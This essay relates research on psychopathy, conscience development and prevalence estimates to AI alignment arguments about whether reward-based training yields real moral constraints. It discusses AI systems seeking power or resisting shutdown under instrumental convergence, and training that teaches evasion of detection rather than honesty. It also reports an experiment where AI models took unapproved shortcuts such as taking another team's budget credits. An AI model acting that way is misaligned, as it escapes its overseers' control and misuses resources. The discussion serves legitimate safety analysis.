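# Psychopathy and individual variation in acquired moral constraints

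## The argument from human variation

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, manipulation, boldness and weak restraint. Psychologists measure it on a scale and sometimes use a cutoff score to define a category. Most people keep some moral rules even when breaking them would be to their benefit, and people who score high in psychopathy are the best-known exception. A good deal of ordinary variation lies in between. Some people keep a rule only while their neighbours keep it, and some object to cruelty but would cheat on their taxes.

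This variation also interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding results. Natural selection also acted on results, yet most people have something like a conscience. Some alignment researchers find this hopeful, while others point to the people with little or no conscience.

### Constraints and calculated rule-keeping

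An acquired moral constraint is a learned disposition to refrain from certain acts even when they would serve one's other goals. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if the robbery were sure to succeed. Such constraints can allow occasional exceptions, so a person who lies to save a life may still have a constraint against lying. Scholars of social norms call the process of acquiring these constraints internalisation. According to *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, internalised norms become goals in themselves and move people to act regardless of other payoffs and sanctions. Internalisation begins in early childhood, and the resulting norms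 are extremely hard to change.

A person can also follow a rule as a means to an end. One shopkeeper gives correct change because cheated customers would tell others, while another does so because short-changing people is wrong. As long as customers count their coins, nobody can tell the two shopkeepers apart. Their behavior differs when a customer cannot count and nobody else is in the shop.

This is a problem for anyone who trains by reward, because trainers can reward only the rule-following they detect. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earned it reward, tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes proposes that people mostly escape this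 because the human brain generates its own reward for conduct that friends would approve of, even when no friend is watching.

### Why a constraint would matter in a machine

AI researchers care about the difference because of instrumental convergence. Some things, such as money, computing power, freedom from interference and continued existence, are useful for almost any purpose. An AI system built to cure a disease and one built to sell shoes have different goals, but neither can do its job once someone switches it off, so both have a reason to prevent that, even without malice. In a standard statement of the idea from 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals.

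Thorstad objects to the inference that agents will seek power because it is useful to them. Power may help an agent that does not pursue it, as the bank example illustrates. The claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments fail to establish it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental paper on a language model at successive stages of training, treats the thesis as conditional, so that capable, goal-directed systems have reasons to seek power under some conditions. On this view, philosophical criticism does not remove the safety concern but changes what its proponents have to show by experiment.

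Thorstad identifies a gap between an agent having a use for power and taking it. A moral constraint would have to keep the agent from taking power even though most goals give it reasons to, and even if it sees those reasons clearly. Following rules only to avoid penalties offers no such protection, because the agent can stop following them as soon as it has enough power to ignore the penalties.

### The argument and the reply

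In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that human values are a rich and neglected source of evidence about alignment. This section sets out an optimistic argument built on their idea, and the usual reply to it.

1. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and human learning strengthens whatever brings reward. Both are outcome-driven processes, meaning that they favour what produced good results and do not inspect motives.
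2. Most people nevertheless hold real moral constraints.
3. So an outcome-driven process can produce agents with real moral constraints.
4. AI training is also an outcome-driven process.
5. So AI training may be able to produce such agents, and the way people acquire their constraints is evidence about how.
6. The reply: the same human process also produces people whose constraints are weak or absent.
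7. So the process yields a distribution, and the decency of the typical person guarantees nothing about any particular product.

Turner and Pope were mainly interested in how people come to value things. Alignment theorists trying to specify a program that would make as much diamond as possible had trouble tying its goal to real diamonds in a way that would survive a change in the program's model of physics. Turner and Pope observed that some people do value diamonds. Genes and upbringing somehow led them to do so, just as they led people to care about others, so both have explanations that researchers can look for.

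Defenders of the argument hold that evolution set up a learning process with fairly crude rewards, and that each person's values grow out of that process during life. They therefore think it is not enough to say that evolution selected for kindness. People come to love their families, for example, although no gene specifies who the members are. Critics object that AI systems will never face the pressures that made empathy useful to human ancestors. Defenders answer that aeroplanes fly without ever having faced evolutionary pressure to do so. This is a fair answer to the claim that machines cannot have constraints, but it gives no reason to think that any given training method will produce them.

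Selection acts on results, so it is puzzling how it could favour a scruple that puts its holder at a disadvantage. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests one way, in which early humans who reasoned about what would work for the group came to think about what "we ought" to do, and these thoughts motivated them directly. The norms may then have extended from people in a particular role to the whole camp and beyond, as larger joint ventures succeeded.

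Simulations that test ideas of this kind tend to produce individuals who differ in how strongly they internalise norms. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated groups whose members could join in collective work and punish those who did not. At first, norms had no effect on the agents' decisions. The capacity to value a norm for its own sake then evolved under a wide range of conditions, and far more easily where groups promoted the punishment of free riders. Most often, agents internalised norms to an intermediate degree, but in some cases a small number would make extreme sacrifices for the group or were completely immune to norms. A press release from NIMBioS, the mathematical biology institute where Gavrilets was an associate director, identifies the immune individuals with psychopaths. This goes beyond the result,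 because immunity to norms is only part of what psychologists mean by psychopathy.

Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, found far fewer internalisers. Half of all actions in their simulated groups went unobserved and so unpunished, and agents knew how likely they were to be caught. Internalisers, who followed the majority of their group even at their own expense, averaged between a third of the population and almost none. They still raised cooperation among everybody else, most strongly when they made up about a tenth of the population. (In a group of cheats, these internalisers cheat.)

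If real societies work at all like that, the second step of the argument is doubtful. A population could behave well because a minority is principled and many others respond to that minority and to the risk of punishment. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) notes that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people, but still do not constrain AI systems. Some of the good conduct that the argument credits to conscience may come from this social environment, and intuition does not settle how much. *Why did you pick caring about each other*, an online discussion of the same argument, estimates that "maybe 50-95%" of people could be trusted not to kill everyone for a large private benefit.

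Some defenders of the argument find the variation among people encouraging. Ranking a thousand people by how much they care about others and picking the first takes about ten bits of selection, since 2^10 is 1,024. If so little selection separates an ordinary person from an exceptionally kind one, then whatever produces kindness can probably be strengthened further, and a developer who understood it could do so. The weak point is the ranking, because a manipulative person would also try to come first.

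Nate Soares, in *niceness is unnatural*, doubts that the human mechanism carries over to AI at all. Soares acknowledges that sociopathy has not spread to the whole human population, which suggests that verifiably caring about people is an advantage in human society. But other traits, such as a reputation for honesty, could have provided the same advantage. Human empathy may also depend on a quirk of the brain, if people use the same machinery to model themselves and others. An AI system that reflects on its own goals might discard kindness once it finds another way to serve the same purpose.

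Thorstad, by contrast, gives a reason to doubt pessimists who infer bad motives from the number of possible ones. One can think of many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that does not make a decent person more likely to harm her. How likely an agent is to do harm depends on how it learned, and from what. This also limits the reply from human variation, because the spread in human character reflects human learning, and a different learning process might give a wider or narrower spread.

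### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Discussions of psychopathy and AI often conflate three claims: that people vary in their moral constraints, that AI training runs would vary too, and that deploying many copies of an AI makes this variation more dangerous.

Personality scales and criminal records give some evidence of how people differ in their moral constraints, but the most direct tests put people in situations where they can gain by cheating and nobody can see who cheated. Researchers also have to separate character from circumstance, since the same person may keep a lost wallet one week and hand one in the next. Even estimates of how common psychopathy is depend on the measure and cut-off used.

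For AI training, the human data can only suggest a hypothesis. A training run produces one set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. To test the hypothesis, a developer would train many models with the same recipe, varying only chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and compare how well a given constraint holds in each. Comparing different companies' models would not be an adequate test, because their recipes differ. The constraint might hold well in every run, poorly in every run, or in a mixture like that seen in humans.

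The danger from copying a model depends on how it is deployed. Each copy is a running instance with the same weights as every other. Running a thousand copies is therefore like hiring the same person a thousand times, rather than hiring a thousand people who each have their own conscience. If the model has a flaw, its copies may fail in the same circumstances. This is called correlated failure, meaning that failures tend to occur together because they have a common cause. Judging the danger requires knowing how often copies fail on the same occasions, how many are running, and whether a single lapse is enough to do serious harm.

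Copying a model could be dangerous even if training runs hardly varied, because every copy would have any flaw common to all the runs. But wide variation between runs might do little harm if developers could identify the bad runs and discard them before release.

### What a failure rate counts

A failure rate can be the share of people, training runs, copies or tasks in which the constraint does not hold, and it is of little use until one knows which.

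Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten AI models a set of simulated computing jobs. Each job had an official route and a tempting shortcut, such as taking budget credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. (The rules allowed it in two of the eight test conditions, so some of the 86 broke no rule.)

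The headline figure depends on the mix of models and jobs tested, so it does not show that one AI system in twenty is untrustworthy. Two Gemini models took the shortcut in about 17% of their attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 84.9% of the cases. When the experimenters blocked the official route, the rate across all ten models rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210.

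The 5.1% is a share of task attempts. It cannot be used to estimate the share of training runs that go wrong, because the experimenters tested finished models and did not retrain any of them. Each attempt was a separate run of a model on a single job, so the share of attempts here is also the share of copies. If each copy worked through hundreds of jobs and counted as a failure after one lapse, the same behaviour could produce a low failure rate per task and a high one per copy.

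## How psychopathy is measured and how common it is

Estimates of the share of adults outside prison who have psychopathy range from 0% to 21%, depending on the instrument, the cut-off score and the kind of people tested.

### The Psychopathy Checklist

Modern measures of psychopathy go back to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s described people who were charming and outwardly normal but felt no remorse. He defined them by personality and held that not all were criminals. The psychologist Robert Hare later turned the description into a rating scale, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. He developed it by studying prisoners and gave criminal conduct more weight than Cleckley had.

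A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores 20 items. An item earns 2 points if it clearly applies, 1 if it applies in part and 0 if it does not. Totals run from 0 to 40, and the usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30. Some researchers use 25 to identify a lesser but still high degree of psychopathy. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, called factors, within which scores tend to rise and fall together. The other two items, promiscuity and many short marriages, belong to no factor.

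| Factor | Items |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiose self-worth, pathological lying, manipulation |
| Affective | Lack of remorse, shallow feeling, callousness, failure to accept responsibility |
| Lifestyle | Need for stimulation, living off others, no realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility |
| Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked parole, many types of crime |

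The affective items come closest to what most people mean by a conscience, but they account for at most 8 of the 40 points. Someone could in principle score zero on all four and still reach 32, though this is unlikely because the factors tend to go together. Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Psychopathy among prisoners in England and Wales*, found correlations between them of 0.44 to 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even so, two people who both score 30 can differ a good deal in how much remorse they feel. Outside prison, the crime items can keep a callous person's score low. Someone who scores zero on delinquency, revoked parole and types of crime needs 30 of the remaining 34 points to reach 30.

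There is a quicker 12-item screening version with a maximum score of 24. Researchers working with offenders usually set its cut-off at 18, or at 13 for the lesser degree.

### Boldness, meanness and disinhibition

In 2009, Christopher Patrick and colleagues proposed an alternative, the triarchic model, which divides psychopathy into three traits: boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness combines social dominance, fearlessness and resilience to stress. Meanness covers callousness, cruelty and a lack of empathy or close attachment. Disinhibition covers impulsiveness, irresponsibility and hostility. The model treats crime as a possible consequence of psychopathy rather than part of its definition. To measure the traits, people rate 58 statements about themselves on a four-point scale from false to true.

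The three traits are not all closely related. *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning* found a correlation of 0.62 between meanness and disinhibition, but only 0.15 between boldness and disinhibition, which is too small to distinguish from chance in that sample. Boldness by itself is often an advantage, and a fearless, impulsive person of average kindness can have a fairly high total psychopathy score.

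The questionnaire also does not agree closely with the Checklist. *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners* cites a study of 152 prison inmates in which the Checklist total correlated 0.35 with meanness and 0.31 with disinhibition. A correlation of 0.35 means one score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Boldness was related only to the Checklist's interpersonal items. Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure*, argue that the questionnaire's 58 statements do not sort into three traits as intended, and that some of what they measure lies outside psychopathy. They prefer the Checklist's four factors.

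Most surveys outside prisons rely on self-report because interviews and file reviews take a lot of time. The Levenson scale, for instance, has 26 items. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* divides them into 16 for "primary" psychopathy, mainly about selfishness and manipulation, and 10 for "secondary" psychopathy, mainly about impulsiveness. All such scales depend on honest answers from people whose traits may include lying. Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007), in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, list dishonesty and lack of insight among the known hazards of self-report.

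### Antisocial personality disorder

Neither the American DSM nor the World Health Organization's ICD, the two main psychiatric manuals, lists psychopathy as a separate diagnosis. The nearest DSM category is antisocial personality disorder. Its standard criteria mostly describe conduct such as repeated lawbreaking, deceit, aggression and irresponsibility. To be diagnosed, an adult must meet three of the seven criteria and have had serious conduct problems before the age of 15. Lack of remorse is only one of the seven, so a person who deeply regrets their fights, debts and arrests can still qualify because of them.

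An alternative model in the DSM's fifth edition comes closer to psychopathy. It requires six of seven traits, including callousness and manipulativeness, and has an optional psychopathy label for people who also show little anxiety, little social withdrawal and a strong need for attention. *The 'antisocial' person* describes a comparison of psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder among 137 women in prison. Both were associated with deception and disregard for social norms, but psychopathy was also linked to remorselessness, and antisocial personality disorder to impulsive aggression. The sample was small and included no men, so the details may not generalise.

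### Prevalence outside and inside prison

In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) pooled 15 studies covering 16 samples and 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. The combined prevalence was 4.5% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). Prevalence was 1.2% (0 to 3.7%) in studies that used the Checklist or its screening version, and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments.

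The instruments may not explain all of that gap, because the samples differed too. Seven of the 16 samples consisted of university students, whose combined rate was 8.1%, compared with 1.9% in samples from the wider community. The rate was higher still in three workplace samples, which included managers. When the researchers analysed instrument and type of sample together, the type of sample still made a clear difference, while the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance. Because the studies included so many students, their 4.5% average is a poor estimate of the rate among adults in any country.

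Surveys designed to represent a population are more useful here, though there are few of them. Coid's group also surveyed 638 people aged 16 to 74 in British households, using the screening version of the Checklist. In *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009), they estimated the prevalence at 0.6%, or about four people in the sample, with a confidence interval of 0.2% to 1.6%. This estimate used the more lenient cut-off of 13, and the stricter cut-off of 18 could not have raised it.

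*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) tried to avoid depending on any one disputed definition of psychopathy. The researchers gave 682 adults a general personality test and translated the competing models of psychopathy into its scales. Under most of the definitions, a person counted as psychopathic if at least 75% of the relevant traits were a standard deviation or more from the average. The 75% threshold matches the Checklist's cutoff of 30 points out of 40. Prevalence was low under every definition, at around 0.55%, or 1.65% with a looser threshold of 60%.

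Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, gave the triarchic questionnaire to 289 adults recruited to match US demographics. Scores followed a bell curve. People with higher totals reported more criminal behaviour, but disinhibition and boldness accounted for the link. Meanness, the trait closest to a missing conscience, was not associated with crime in this sample.

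Psychopathy rates are far higher in prisons. In the North American reference samples for the Checklist, 15.7% of male and 10.3% of female prisoners scored 30 or more, as did 19% of the 4,865 men in the sample that Guay and colleagues analysed. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of people convicted of homicide in which 27.8% met a cut-off of 30 and 34.4% met a cut-off of 25.

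Many of the North American samples came from medium- and high-security prisons, where difficult prisoners are concentrated. Coid and colleagues drew 496 people from a survey of all 131 prisons in England and Wales, and found that the prevalence of psychopathy was 7.7% among men and 1.9% among women. Prisoners with strong psychopathic traits were more likely to be in prison for common, petty crimes than the research on high-security prisons suggests.

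Researchers disagree about the right cut-off score even when they use the same instrument. Some have argued that British prisoners show certain signs only at higher levels of the underlying trait, so a fair British cut-off would be 25, or 28 on a later calculation. Hare and two colleagues put the necessary adjustment at half a point.

### A distinct class or the end of a continuum

A cut-off would be less arbitrary if psychopaths formed a distinct group, as people with a particular infection do, because it could be set where it best separated them from everyone else. Psychologists test for such a group with taxometric analysis, a family of methods for detecting a hidden class in a set of scores.

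One of these methods relies on how strongly traits are linked. In a crowd of men and women, taller people tend to have deeper voices, but the link is much weaker among the men alone or the women alone. Suppose an analyst sorts the crowd by a third trait related to sex, such as grip strength, and measures the link between height and voice in one slice at a time. The link will be strongest in the slices that contain both men and women. A peak like this suggests two classes, while a flat line suggests a continuum.

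Early studies seemed to find a distinct class of psychopaths. In 1994 Harris, Rice and Quinsey reported one among 653 mentally disordered offenders, though only in the antisocial items. Guay and colleagues object that the raters worked from files alone, that the sample mixed different groups, and that the peak looks flat on a graph with a longer vertical axis. Another team added 60 juvenile offenders to a sample of mostly ordinary schoolchildren to improve its chances of finding a class, but mixing two populations can create the appearance of a class.

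Guay and colleagues ran several taxometric tests on the scores of their 4,865 offenders and compared the results with those from data simulated with and without a hidden class. The real scores resembled the data simulated without one, both overall and within each factor. Edens, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, also found no hidden class among 876 prison inmates and people in court-ordered drug treatment. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* extends the finding to callous-unemotional traits in young people (low guilt, low concern for others and shallow feeling).

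Like psychopathy, most psychological differences are matters of degree. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, reviewed 317 taxometric findings on many kinds of psychological differences, and those favouring a continuum outnumbered those favouring a distinct class by five to one. Studies that did not compare their data with simulations were much more likely to report a class, so many of the older reports of classes are probably spurious.

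Some evidence suggests that psychopaths do form a distinct class. *Psychopathic personality in the general population* (2017) reports that a statistical search for subgroups among 2,500 adults found five in each sex, one of them psychopathic. But this kind of search can also divide a continuum into groups. Guay and colleagues themselves give a better reason to doubt that psychopathy is a continuum. Several distinct causes could produce scores that blend smoothly into each other, and a measure closer to the biology might still find a class. Until one does, they recommend that lawyers describe defendants as "high on measures of psychopathy" instead of calling them "psychopaths".

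### What a cut-off does to the rate

If psychopathy scores in the whole population follow a single normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of people who "have psychopathy" depends only on how many standard deviations above the average the cutoff is.

| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the average | Share of people above it | People per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | about 0.6% | 6,200 |
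| 2.3 | about 1% | 10,700 |
| 1.7 | about 4.5% | 44,600 |

These shares are close to the British household figure, the combined figure for the Checklist and the overall figure from the 2021 meta-analysis. Lowering the cutoff from the highest to the lowest, a change of 0.8 of a standard deviation (equivalent to 12 IQ points), multiplies the rate by seven even though the people are the same. About six times as many people fall between these two cutoffs as above the highest, and people just below a cutoff hardly differ from those just above it.

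A small difference in average score between groups also produces a large relative difference in the share of people above a high line. If everybody's score rose by 0.2 of a standard deviation, the share above the highest line would go from 0.6% to 1.1%. The 2021 meta-analysis found psychopathy in 7.9% of men and 2.9% of women. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, those rates correspond to an average difference of only about half a standard deviation.

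Real scores need not follow this curve. Berluti and colleagues found a bell-shaped distribution using the triarchic questionnaire, but on the Checklist's screening version most British householders scored close to zero, with a tail of higher scores. Most people will score low on a list of serious problems, whereas their scores on questions about boldness are more spread out.

A prevalence of 1% therefore means that one person in a hundred scores above a chosen cutoff on a chosen instrument. When both are held constant, the figure is a good way to compare prisoners with people living in households. It does not measure how often conscience fails, because the score also counts impulsiveness, boldness or a criminal record, for example, and researchers dispute how well a high score tracks a lack of empathy. To measure that, one would have to define failure as specific conduct, such as stealing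 a certain sum when nobody could find out, and count the people who do it, and the result would depend on the sum chosen.

Critics of the optimistic argument point to people whose moral constraints are weak or absent. Measurements of psychopathy support "weak" much better than "absent". They suggest that psychopathic traits vary gradually and extend well into the ordinary population, rather than being confined to a distinct 1% of people. The 1% and 4.5% figures depend on a cut-off that psychologists chose for classifying people, so any guess based on them about how many AI training runs would go wrong depends on that cut-off too.

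## How conscience develops and why it sometimes does not

Suppose a three-year-old hits a playmate to get a toy. The playmate cries and a parent looks cross. Most children find both unpleasant, and after enough episodes the thought of hitting brings back some of the bad feeling. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes this as conditioning in which the victim's distress acts as a punishment. Later the child holds back even when no adult is in the room. This is an acquired moral constraint, because the bad feeling comes from the thought of the act and no longer depends on anyone finding out.

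*Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) reviews three long-running studies of about 100 families each, which tested guilt and restraint separately. To test for guilt, an experimenter hands the child an object, explains how special it is and asks the child to promise to be careful. The experimenter has rigged the object to break in the child's hands. Observers note whether the child looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologises, and the experimenter then produces an intact copy and reassures the child. To test restraint, adults leave the child alone with attractive toys that a parent has forbidden, or with a game the child cannot win without cheating.

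Children who showed more guilt tended to behave better when alone, both at the time and later. The connection was only moderate, and a child's general level of guilt or restraint explained less than half of the variation in any one test.

Kochanska and Aksan distinguish children who eagerly take up a parent's wishes from those who obey only while the parent keeps up the pressure. The eager children later behaved better when alone. Two toddlers who tidy up equally well in front of their mother can therefore differ in how far they have made the rule their own.

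### Where the learning can fail

Theories of psychopathy differ on which part of this process goes wrong. The neuroscientist James Blair thinks it is the response to the victim. In *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, he writes that the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, links harmful acts to the distress they cause. It passes this information to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to guide choices. If the amygdala responds weakly to crying or a frightened face, the person never learns to associate hitting with something bad. They may still understand what the victim is going through. *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995) reports that psychopaths did well on difficult tests of working out what others think but showed little bodily arousal in response to signs of distress.

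The psychologist David Lykken attributed the failure of conscience in psychopathy to a general lack of fear. On his theory, a fearless child learns as little from a scolding as from a playmate's tears, because the prospect of punishment does not worry the child much. *Psychopathy and Pride*, a test of Lykken's ideas, cites evidence that children with marked callous traits respond less than others to parenting that relies on guilt, shame or punishment.

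Other theories hold that people with psychopathy can feel fear but fail to notice warnings when they are pursuing something else. *Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience in Disinhibitory Psychopathology* treats self-control as balancing attention between the dominant cues in a situation and the less prominent ones. On this view, a child intent on a toy would hardly notice another child crying.

Lykken tested his theory in 1957 with an experiment on passive avoidance, which means learning not to do something because it brings punishment. Participants worked through a "mental maze" of 20 choices, pressing one of four levers at each. One lever was correct, and one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. The psychopathic participants learned the route about as well as the comparison group, but they were worse at learning to avoid the shocks.

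In 1986 Joseph Newman and David Kosson showed prisoners a series of numbers. Pressing a button for some numbers won money, and pressing it for others lost money. Psychopathic prisoners pressed for the losing numbers more often than other prisoners did, but they did just as well as the others when the task involved only losses. Low fear does not easily explain this result, because prisoners who simply feared punishment less should have done badly on both tasks. Newman's group also used a card game in which nine of the first ten cards won and the odds then worsened steadily. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing for too long, but a forced pause of a few seconds after each card removed the difference between them and other prisoners.

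Psychopathic prisoners have also shown difficulty with reversal learning. In a 2006 experiment by Budhani, Richell and Blair, participants chose between two images, one of which usually earned points, until the experimenters switched which one did without warning. Psychopathic prisoners learned the original rule normally but made more mistakes after the switch. Blair attributes this kind of difficulty to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

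These tasks suggest that people with psychopathy are slow to change what they are doing in response to negative feedback, which favours the attention theories over a simple lack of fear. The tasks provide less evidence about Blair's main claim, because they involve no harm to anyone but the player. The participants were also adults, mostly in prison, so their results are only indirect evidence of what went wrong in early childhood.

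### The dispute over brain scans

Blair's theory and several others include claims about particular brain regions. These claims draw on studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who struggle with some of the same tasks as people with psychopathy, including reversal learning. But these patients rarely develop the full set of psychopathic traits, so researchers turned to brain scans of people with high psychopathy scores.

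Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, collected 101 scanning studies of adults that covered this region and two of its neighbours. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4% found no significant relation with psychopathy. If there were no relation, about 5% of tests would still be significant by chance, so the remaining 14.6% is more than chance alone would produce. But researchers and journals tend to prefer positive findings, which could account for some of the excess.

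Small studies can miss real effects, and some of these seem to have done so. In the smallest third of studies, which averaged 22 people, 93.6% of tests for activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were null, compared with 81.7% in the largest third, which averaged 123. The direction of the findings is a bigger problem for the theories. If psychopathy involved an underactive region, larger studies should mostly find less activity. A quarter of the large studies that tested total psychopathy scores did find less, but a fifth found more. The differences in activity were also scattered across the front of the brain. Studies using empathy tasks supported the theories somewhat better, with three in eight finding lower activity in people with higher total scores.

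Larsen, who also worked on the 2024 review, explains in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* why readers may have a different impression. Larsen and three colleagues counted 791 results from studies of brain structure, and 64% were null. In 45 review articles from the same period, an average of only about 9% of the reported results were null. Larsen concludes that there is no reliable evidence of any brain abnormality in psychopathy. That is a reasonable conclusion about the scans, but Blair could still be right that some people do not learn from distress, even if the cause is not where he placed it. A difference in how people learn does not have to show up as a consistent difference in the size or activity of one brain region.

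### Why the same parenting has different effects

If fear helps a child learn from a scolding, fearful and fearless children should need different upbringings. Kochanska (1997) tested this in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* with 103 children aged two and three, and measured their consciences again at four and five. Among the fearful toddlers, those whose mothers used gentle discipline had stronger consciences at four. For the fearless children, a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted conscience at both ages.

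Kochanska's explanation is that a mild rebuke makes a fearful child just anxious enough to take in the message but hardly registers with a fearless one. Harsher punishment would register, but it would make the fearless child too angry and resentful to adopt the rule. A fearless child who enjoys the parent's company has another reason to do what the parent wants. Kochanska and Aksan report that the pattern also appeared when researchers measured fearfulness by the skin's electrical response to emotional images and sounds. They also report that children whose mothers relied on force showed less guilt and restraint.

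Later work partly supports this. *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* found that parental warmth between the ages of three and six predicted a stronger conscience a year later, and lower psychopathic traits after that. The extra benefit for less fearful children was only marginal. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems* found that fearless children tended to receive less warmth and more punishment from their parents, perhaps because milder methods had not worked.

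### Genes and upbringing

The effects of parenting are hard to isolate in ordinary families because parents also pass on their genes. In *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021) found that parents with more psychopathic traits were harsher and less warm, and that their teenage children were more callous. Either the parents' genes or their parenting could be responsible.

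Twin studies separate the two by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, analysed 6,743 pairs of British seven-year-olds. Scores for callous-unemotional traits correlated 0.65 between identical twins and 0.37 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation is genetic:

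2 × (0.65 − 0.37) = 0.56

Identical twins are a little more alike than genes alone would make them, and the extra 0.09 (0.65 − 0.56) is the effect of growing up in the same home. The remaining 0.35, which researchers call the non-shared environment, is everything that makes identical twins differ, such as separate friends, illness and luck, plus errors in the questionnaire. A full statistical model gave similar figures of 59% for genes, 7% for the shared home and 34% for the non-shared environment.

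*Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (Viding and colleagues, 2005), one of the first studies of this kind, used teachers' ratings of 3,687 twin pairs and focused on children with very high scores. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) used mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs at four ages between 7 and 16 to estimate each child's underlying level of these traits.

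| Study | What it measured | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viding and colleagues (2005) | Very high scores at age 7, Britain | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Underlying level from 7 to 16, Britain | 76.5% | 1.8% | 21.7% |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Scores at age 7, Britain | 59% | 7% | 34% |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Scores at ages 6 to 11, poorer US neighbourhoods | 51% | 0% | 49% |

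The three British rows come from the same long-running twin project, so they are not independent evidence. The figure from Takahashi and colleagues is the highest partly because combining measurements from several ages reduces measurement error.

Viding's group also studied children with serious behaviour problems. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* reports that genes accounted for 81% of the problem behaviour in callous children and 30% in those who were not callous. This suggests that callous children misbehave for different reasons from other difficult children, but the samples were small and the margins of error overlap.

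These percentages describe differences between children in a particular population. They do not mean that two-thirds of any one child's callousness comes from genes, or that it cannot change. Takahashi and colleagues found that scores at 7 and 16 correlated only 0.31, so many callous seven-year-olds were not unusually callous as teenagers. Genes also influenced the change, but these were mostly different from the genes that influenced the starting level.

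Researchers have not found the genes behind callous-unemotional traits. Viding, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, estimated heritability directly from the DNA of unrelated children. Their estimate was near zero, although data from twins in the same project gave the usual high estimate. The DNA method detects only the added-up effects of common variants, so rare variants or combinations of genes may explain the gap. Twin studies may also overstate the role of genes.

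Callousness may also have more than one cause. Some callous children are anxious and others are not, and clinicians suspect that the anxious ones have often become callous in response to abuse or other hardship. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the non-shared environment mattered more as anxiety rose, both in Britain and in the United States. In the British sample, the influence of genes fell as anxiety rose, but that result depended on how the researchers set up the model. They had no data on abuse, so they could not test the clinicians' suspicion directly.

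Adoption gives a cleaner test of parenting, because the people who raise the child did not supply the genes. An American project followed 561 children adopted soon after birth, typically at two days old. Children whose birth mothers reported a history of serious antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous at 27 months. The researchers also visited some of the homes when the children were 18 months old and counted how often the adoptive mother praised or thanked the child during three minutes of tidying up. Children who received more praise and thanks were less callous at 27 months, even after allowing for how callous they had been at 18 months.

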